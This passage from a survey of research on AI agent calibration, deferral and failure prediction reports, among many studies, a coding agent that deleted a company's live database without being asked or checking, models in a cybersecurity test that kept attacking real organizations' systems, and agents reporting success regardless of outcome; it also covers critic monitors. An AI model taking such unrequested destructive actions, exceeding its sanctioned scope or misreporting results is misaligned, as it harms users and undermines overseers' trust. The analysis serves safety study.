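| No reward for accurate and consistent claims | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model frozen while the action model trains | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary instead of labeled claims | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| One model trained to act on the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |

A finer scale of uncertainty helped both models, and the plain summary did worst. But Agent-BRACE's advantage over ordinary training was 14.5 points with the weaker model and only 5.3 with the stronger one. On cooking games, which weren't used in training, the stronger model won 69.0% with Agent-BRACE, 69.5% with no training and 75.5% with ordinary training.

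Better calibration probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Over the first fourteen steps of a game, the Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 to 0.28. That is still worse than the 0.25 a belief model would get by assigning 50% to every claim, although Singh and colleagues describe it as better than chance. The scoring may partly explain this, since it counts "unknown" as a probability of about 0, so a true claim with that label gets the worst possible score. The large drop when the belief model is frozen suggests that joint training helps by teaching the belief model to record what the action model needs.

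### Forecasts that nobody can make

Every question in these tasks has an answer that the agent could find by looking. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asks what agents do when looking would not help. In the main test, a client asks whether an asset's price will be higher ten trading days later. The model can answer with a probability, search the web for information available up to the day of the question, or decline and explain that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment.

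Twelve leading models faced 40 such cases, half of which turned out "yes".

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A professional-looking panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In three other domains, the models also got questions that they could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. They answered almost all of these, with one error in 859 answers, so the panel didn't simply confuse them.

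In a separate comparison with 24 events, Aggarwal replaced the numbers on the panel with values for the same asset from another date.

| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Short, with the price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full and real | 37.6% |
| Full, with real prices but false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full, with every number false | 36.8% |

Aggarwal describes the 24.5% as the rate with no panel, but according to the method description, the models saw a short one. The increase of about 12 points therefore comes from lengthening the panel. In another test, the commitment rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

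False panels unsurprisingly worked as well as real ones. A model had no way to tell them apart, because the false numbers were consistent with one another and the dates were later than the models' training data. Even a perfect forecaster would have treated the two alike. The result shows that no one can tell from a reply whether the data behind it was genuine, and that anyone who controls what an agent sees can make it more willing to answer.

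### How much the 54% means

A commitment in this experiment may be harmless, since a model that tells the client there is a 51% chance of a rise has said almost the same thing as one that declines. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel is 7.5%. The models' stated probabilities averaged 4.7 points from 50% with the question alone and 7.7 points with the panel, so they changed much less than how often the models committed. The prompt also gave no penalty for a wrong answer, so there is no threshold to compare the models with.

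The answers still scored slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. The AUROC was 0.346, so events that happened usually had lower stated probabilities than events that didn't. But the 257 answers concern only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time. They mostly expected recent trends to continue, so a chance market reversal could explain much of this result.

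The average also hides large differences between models. In the comparison of real and false panels, three models from Anthropic accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed on 4.2% of cases with the short panel and 62.5% with the full one. Three other models committed almost every time regardless of what they saw, and four never did. However, one of these four mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read.

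A model's commitment rate in one test doesn't predict its rate in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of cases with the full panel in that comparison but on none in a later test on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86.1%. Aggarwal acknowledges that the weather questions are the weakest part of the later test, because forecasts ten days ahead have some skill. The study is a single-author preprint, so the exact rates need independent confirmation.

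Aggarwal's most useful result came from telling the models to classify the question before acting. With the full panel, they labeled the question inherently unpredictable 90% of the time, and overall commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. Across the cases with the full panel and those with the question alone, they committed on only 0.4% of the questions they had labeled this way. These figures imply that the models committed almost every time they did not call a question unpredictable, so their actions closely followed the label once they had written it down. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced commitment only to 47.6%.

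### When models hand a decision to a person

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) directly test the choice to defer. They use the rule from the flight-booking example, with a confidence threshold of 1 − c_ℓ/c_w, where c_ℓ is the cost of asking a person and c_w is the cost of a mistake.

Eight language models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy and estimated the level at which each model would pass half its cases to a person. The last column gives the cost ratio for which this level would be the right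 threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it defers half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, compared with asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite ratio |

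The prompts in this test didn't mention the downsides of each choice, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally change its policy on mistakes. Neither model size nor developer predicts the threshold. The thresholds are rough estimates, because they come from a straight line fitted to data that sometimes rose where it should have fallen.

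DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it still deferred after they removed the statistical rule. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

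A model's confidence in itself also did little to predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model but deferred very often, while GPT-5-mini was slightly underconfident in most groups and acted alone most readily.

### Paying for help that can't be worth it

An agent that defers too often usually loses only what it takes to ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) made that loss large enough to matter. It gave seven models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, and they could either answer each one or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert also incurred a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting. The prompt stated both penalties and the expert's accuracy.

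If the expert is right 80% of the time, there is no fee and waiting subtracts 0.1 from the score, then asking has an expected score of 0.7. The model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 70%. If waiting subtracts 1.5, the model scores −0.5 even when the expert is right, but 0 when it answers wrongly itself, so asking is always a mistake. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, asking lowers the expected score from 0.6 to −0.7.

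With that fee, all seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. A broader test covered 46 models, with an expert who was right 80% of the time and no fixed fee. When the penalty for waiting was highest, 16 of them clearly asked on more than half the questions.

You and colleagues measured the seven models' confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention the expert. After they rescaled it using other questions, the confidence was well calibrated, with errors between 0.018 and 0.059, so they could calculate how often each model should have asked the expert at each penalty for waiting. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, asking should have fallen by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the models it rose by 12 to 14.

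The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often the agents asked for help. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a drop of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The models may have responded more to the mention of an expert's reply than to the points deducted for it. In another test, adding that the expert would answer after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, made five of the seven models ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

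You et al. turned off the models' reasoning mode in the main tests and read each choice from the first symbol of the reply. The seven main models were also fairly small. Agents that reason first may do better, so these rates may not be typical of the strongest systems.

### Why a calibrated belief isn't enough

To choose well, an agent needs a probability, the costs, and a correct comparison between them. Calibration concerns only the probability.

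Suppose a booking program is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0, but defers only when its confidence is below 53%, as GPT-5-mini does. Under the earlier payoffs, a right booking scores 10, a wrong one scores −100, and asking first subtracts 1, so the program should act alone only when its confidence is above 99.1%. At 60% confidence it buys the ticket anyway, for an expected score of −34, whereas asking would have scored 9.

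You et al. give the clearest evidence that real models have this gap, because no belief about the question could justify giving up 1.5 points for help. Their evidence from the conditions where help took fewer points is a little weaker, because the calibrated confidence came from a separate prompt and the researchers rescaled it with answers the model never saw. The model may not have had that number available when it chose.

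Aggarwal's experiment supports the distinction less directly than the paper's title suggests. The stated probabilities were poor, so the models weren't ignoring a calibrated forecast. They also may not have classified the questions as unpredictable until the instructions made them check whether the answers were knowable. If so, the models had been missing that check, and they acted consistently once they had made it.

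In all these studies, models' beliefs influence their actions. In You and colleagues' main experiment, every model asked more often when its confidence was lower. All eight models in *Act or Escalate?* deferred less as the stated accuracy rose. This agrees with earlier evidence that Gemma 27B's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. But models also respond to the length of a panel or the wording of a price, and their thresholds can be far from those that would minimize expected loss. Testing only calibration would miss these errors.

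### Stating the costs and leaving room to reason

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent how bad its mistakes are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as deferring, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. They then measured how often each model made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
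|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. Extra reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it defer less. Combining the two changes worked. Similarly, Qwen3-8B needed both the probabilities and time to reason in the box game. The sizes of these gains are less certain because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

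Giving models the expected score of each option helps them choose between options, but it can make their own answers to questions worse. You et al. tested seven models on a purely numerical version of the task. Given only accuracies and costs, the models chose the better option 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. With both expected scores in the prompt, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But when three of the models also had to answer a real question, a table of expected scores made their own answers less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in the original version of the test. The effect on their total scores ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a gain of 0.026, and the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm, so the extra length was not the main cause.

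### Fine-tuning, and a rule outside the model

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, produced larger improvements. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on movie recommendations, which weren't in its training data.

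The model had learned to do the calculation, but when the prompt no longer stated an accuracy, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It then did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. An agent in ordinary use would need a reliable estimate of its accuracy from another source, because its own estimate may not be good enough.

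You et al. trained three models on their consultation task and reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions. But one of them, SmolLM3-3B, did worse than before training when waiting costs were higher than any it had trained on. The trained models were also less consistent across groups of three combinations of accuracy and cost that gave the same expected score for asking. They made different choices within 11% to 31% of these groups, compared with 5% to 10% for the untrained models. Lower consistency doesn't necessarily mean worse choices, since a model that asks every time is perfectly consistent, but it shows that training didn't teach the models to rely only on the expected score.

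Aggarwal trained a much smaller model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Afterwards the model committed on none of the 40 original cases, with or without a panel, and still answered every question it could answer from the data. In a test of whether it had simply learned to decline anything about the future, it declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether a 25-minute alarm would ring before the hour, but declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as the result of a covered die.

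The training stopped working reliably when the required format allowed only a decision and a probability, with no space for reasoning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. On unanswerable ones, most versions now often called the search tool instead of declining, although the tool couldn't provide information about the future. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, answered all 48 questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities on average 18.5 points away from 50%. Aggarwal notes that the test cases differed as well as the format, so the format may not fully explain the results. Still, a developer who asks for short, machine-readable replies should test the agent in that exact format.

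The training also made the model's stated confidence less reliable. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. Under the rigid format, the model's average confidence was 84%, but only 57% of its answers were right.

Another option is to have the models answer and a separate program compare the costs. You et al. tested this with eight models that could either answer trivia questions themselves or consult a larger model. The program chose between the two stored answers using the smaller model's calibrated confidence, the larger model's accuracy and the cost of consulting it. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. A simpler program that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did just as well. In this task, the gain therefore came from applying the costs correctly, and knowing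 which questions were hard added nothing measurable.

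## Coding agents that overrate their success and act without checking

A separate program can weigh the consequences correctly, but it still needs the probability that the agent is right. For trivia questions, that probability came from a record of past answers. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run commands for dozens of steps, and no two tasks are quite alike, so a developer may have little evidence besides the agent's own estimate, which is usually much too high.

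### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test set in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. A second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success at three stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change to the code, or *patch*. It could read code but not run it.

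| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates made before and after the work had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The errors leaned toward overconfidence. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, while on successful tasks only 11% were below 30%.

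Confidence usually fell as the work went on, which brought the averages closer to the actual success rates. But it fell about as much on successes as on failures, so a drop didn't help predict failure. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of success was ten points too low, and once the reviewer saw a finished patch, it was 34 points too high.

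The estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewer had more information. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimate was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

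None of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Even if seeing the patch made no difference, the earlier estimate would do better for all three models at least one time in eight. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence that estimating early helps.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The ban on running code may matter more, because it kept the reviewer from seeing the test results. A coding agent in ordinary use can often run tests, and its estimates may be better when it does.

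### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to find problems before estimating a patch's chance of working. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalog return a missing identifier by adding it to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the output, and gave it 25%.

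Looking for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The new instructions lowered GPT's estimates about equally, by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. A developer could make that adjustment without a second review. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's ordinary estimates using known results, the calibration error fell to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. If those differences between failures and successes are real, the reviewers were finding actual faults, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

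On these results, a company that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would accept 72% of the faulty patches after ordinary reviews and 45% after bug-hunting reviews. Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Why long tasks are harder to calibrate

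Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the agent must get every one right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of success is p²⁰, which is 82% when p is 0.99 but 54% when p is 0.97. An agent that believes p is 0.99 when it is 0.97 therefore overestimates its chance of success by about 27 points. Over 100 steps, the same two values of p give 37% and 5%.

Such small differences are hard to measure. A sample of 200 steps, each marked right or wrong, leaves a standard error of about one percentage point. The alternative is to record whether whole tasks succeed, but then each long, expensive run provides only one data point.

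But real steps aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this assumption by giving models segments of work separately and then in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate segments. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on, so some mistakes don't count.

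Steps that succeed or fail together can also produce such a gap. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 90% of tasks, but on the other 10% it misunderstands something and gets each step right only 70% of the time. Its average is still 97% per step, yet it completes 90% of 20-step tasks, not the 54% expected if steps failed independently. Nearly all the risk is in a few tasks, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern, in which runs either go well or go badly wrong, and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

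*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that the risk of failure within a run rises after an error, and models a run as moving between a clean state and a contaminated one. In that model, an agent's chance of getting through a long run depends mainly on how often it detects its errors and recovers.

In a simple model, each step has a chance q of introducing an error, and the agent has a chance r of fixing an existing error at any later step. After many steps, the chance that the work contains an error settles at q/(q + r). An agent with q = 3% and r = 50% finishes about 94% of long tasks without an error. An agent with q = 1% that never fixes errors finishes only 82% of 20-step tasks without one, and fewer as tasks get longer.

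*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that current agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake. In 84.1% of failed runs on software and computer-use tasks, the last step looked correct by itself, so a reviewer who concentrates on the end of a run would miss most failures. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake.

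Some mistakes produce no signal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. A wrong field name caused an error message that the agent could respond to, but when the agent assumed, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards belonged in a refrigerator, the code ran normally. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that an agent also has fewer ways to recover as a task goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

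### Scores that use the whole run

One response is to ignore the agent's stated confidence and calculate a score from the record of its work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents a method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), that starts with the probability the model assigned to each token, or piece of text, it produced. HTC turns these probabilities into 48 measurements, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and its level at the first and last steps. A simple statistical model, fitted to past runs, then combines the measurements into a probability of success.

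This table compares HTC with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions that the agent answered with the help of tools.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Very difficult exam questions (HLE) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

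On the exam questions, HTC almost eliminated the calibration error by learning that the agent usually fails on such questions. It only slightly improved the ranking of questions the agent would get right above those it would get wrong.

That knowledge doesn't carry over well to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on a different set of reasoning questions and applied it to the exam, its AUROC was still about 0.645, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. A developer who uses such a score for a new kind of work has to recalibrate it. Training on seven sets of questions worked better. On an eighth set, which tests general assistants, that version had a lower calibration error than one trained on the eighth set (0.118 vs. 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 vs. 0.686).

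*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes before it produces text. The more successful method averages the internal states from the end of each action over the run and trains a simple classifier to predict success from that average. A second method measures how much the internal state changes from one step to the next.

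They tested three small open models on shell commands, database queries and Python programs. For the largest model, token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63, HTC gave 0.66 to 0.74, and the classifier gave 0.71 to 0.84. One of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task, though not always the same one. The score with the best calibration error was often nearly useless. When one model wrote Python, for example, token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

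The runs in these tests had at most ten turns, so the results may not hold for longer runs. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which a company that uses a model through an API usually doesn't have.

Both HTC and the classifier score a finished run. A developer can use such a score to decide which work a person should review, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action partway through the run. Stopping one requires an estimate at every step. Many existing methods produce this estimate by combining the uncertainty of all the steps so far. Oh and colleagues object that these methods treat every step as adding uncertainty, even a question to the user.

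*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) instead trains an agent to state its confidence at each step, and rewards it according to how the whole attempt turns out. In simulated household tasks, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent less successful. Separate training on recorded runs raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text games, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on online shopping.

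These AUROCs are easy to misread because a score can rank steps correctly by tracking how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how far along the run is. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a formula that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent on the first two kinds of task. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond those two factors.

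It had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports the same weakness in other failure-prediction data, where early scores could hardly distinguish between attempts at the same task. A score like this can help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to interrupt an attempt that has just begun.

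### A live database deleted on an assumption

On April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that contained the live database, which was hosted by a company called Railway.

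When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact, but it shows which checks were available.

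The agent could have looked up where the volume was in use, probably in seconds. It could have read the documentation to learn how serious a mistake would be. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee quotes the documentation's warning that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data. The agent could also have asked Crane, which would have meant a short interruption.

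The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

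The two accounts differ on whether the access token that made the deletion possible could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

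Nobody recorded how confident the agent was, so we can't tell from this case whether its confidence was miscalibrated. Its clearer fault was taking a drastic step without first doing a check that would have required almost no effort.

### Why irreversible actions need more confidence

In the flight-booking example, acting alone was better than asking only if p was above 1 − c/(G + L). That rule treats every mistake as final. Suppose instead that, with probability d, someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. Undoing it costs u, after which the agent can do the right thing and still gain G. If nobody notices in time, the loss is L. Acting alone then has an expected value of

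pG + (1 − p)[d(G − u) − (1 − d)L].

This is greater than G − c, the value of asking, when

p > 1 − c / [du + (1 − d)(G + L)].

If nobody can undo the action, d is 0 and the formula reduces to the original rule. If someone can always undo it, d is 1 and L drops out, leaving 1 − c/u. The table uses a gain of 10 for the right action and losses of 10,000 for a permanent mistake, 5 for undoing a mistake and 1 for asking.

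| Chance of undoing a mistake | Confidence needed to act alone | Acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.99% | 1 in 10,010 |
| 90% | 99.90% | 1 in 1,006 |
| 99% | 99.05% | 1 in 105 |
| 99.9% | 93.3% | 1 in 15 |
| 100% | 80% | 1 in 5 |

The agent's possible gain is the same in every row. The threshold rises only because a mistake is more likely to be permanent.

An agent needs more confidence to skip a check that costs less. If looking up the volume would have settled the matter and cost 0.01, a hundredth as much as asking a person, the agent would have needed 99.9999% confidence to justify skipping the lookup.

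No developer can realistically verify confidence at that level. To be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 test cases with no mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, when Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, only about 20% of the patches worked. Always requiring a check before permanent deletions is therefore safer than relying on any threshold for the agent's own confidence.

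An undo option lowers the confidence an agent needs before acting, but only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour undo window would have been enough. By contrast, if an agent stores the wrong rental price and the software keeps running, nobody may notice for weeks.

### Tests that the models took for simulations

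An agent can also misjudge the stakes by mistaking real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find hidden information in a fictional computer network. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that helped run the tests, and three models reached the systems of real organizations. At first, all three took these systems to be part of the exercise.

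The three models responded differently to signs that the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized this in all four runs but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026. It actually was 2026, so the date was no evidence either way. The model never reconsidered, and it interpreted later activity by real systems as scripted. The third model, an internal research version, found that a computer it had reached had no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

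Anthropic thinks the models' original belief was arguably reasonable, because they had explicit instructions and such tests often include realistic details. It also cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

Even a reasonable belief may not justify the action. With the payoffs from the table, an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation can expect

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1

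from an action that would do permanent harm in the real world. It should stop and ask, although it is probably right. Mythos 5 had already identified what would follow if it was wrong, so it had what it needed to see that being fairly sure was not enough.

### Rules for destructive actions

Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, already described guardrails that can stop commands that might alter or destroy live systems. Cursor also advertises a Plan Mode that limits an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In its reply to Crane, the agent cited another rule, which forbids destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly requests them. A rule that lists particular commands will miss others that do the same damage. Read literally, this one didn't apply because the agent deleted the volume through Railway rather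 than Git.

A rule in an agent's instructions also works only if the agent follows it. Crane argues that the service receiving the command should enforce the rule by requiring a confirmation that the agent can't complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner.

Railway instead added a delay before deletions. Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab reports that both routes now allow 48 hours and that Railway also delays deleting backups. Railway's own agent must let the user review destructive changes before they take effect.

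Unlike a confirmation, a delay doesn't interrupt anyone when the agent is right. But the new rule, as Abdelwahab describes it, covers deletions, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent overwrote good records with bad ones. Even for deletions, it protects only customers who discover the mistake within two days.

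## When a correct failure warning does not help

Rules and delays protect a user only from the actions they cover. A developer can also have a second model watch the agent, predict when a run will fail, and step in. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a small language model that estimates the chance of failure as the agent works. The critic ranked failures above successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. But when its warnings triggered interventions, one agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points.

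### What the interventions did

Whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's input. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps. The table gives success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Add a warning |
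|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

Calibrating the critic changed these success rates by at most two points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded. After a single undo, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more warnings.

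A critic with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms, especially when it checks every step. If it wrongly flags 10% of the steps in good runs, and its errors are independent, a good five-step run has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

Vasudev and colleagues consider the critic's accuracy a secondary factor. With Qwen, intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test. A critic with 23 times as many parameters predicted failure no better. But false alarms do matter. They estimate that with a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, MiniMax would have gained 4 points instead of losing 26.

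A perfect critic would have raised success rates by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, although that would require a perfect judge of finished work.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention then gains pr and loses (1 − p)d, so the change in the success rate is

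pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when p(r + d) is greater than d, or

p > d/(r + d).

If interventions are as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a good one, r equals d and the threshold is 50%. MiniMax failed only 36% of the HotPotQA questions on its own, so intervening would have made its results worse even then.

The condition favored intervention in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food or putting objects away. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the threshold was

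0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%.

The failure rate was above the threshold, and the expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points. The pilot showed a gain of 4.7 points, but this agreement does not test the formula, because p, r and d came from the same runs.

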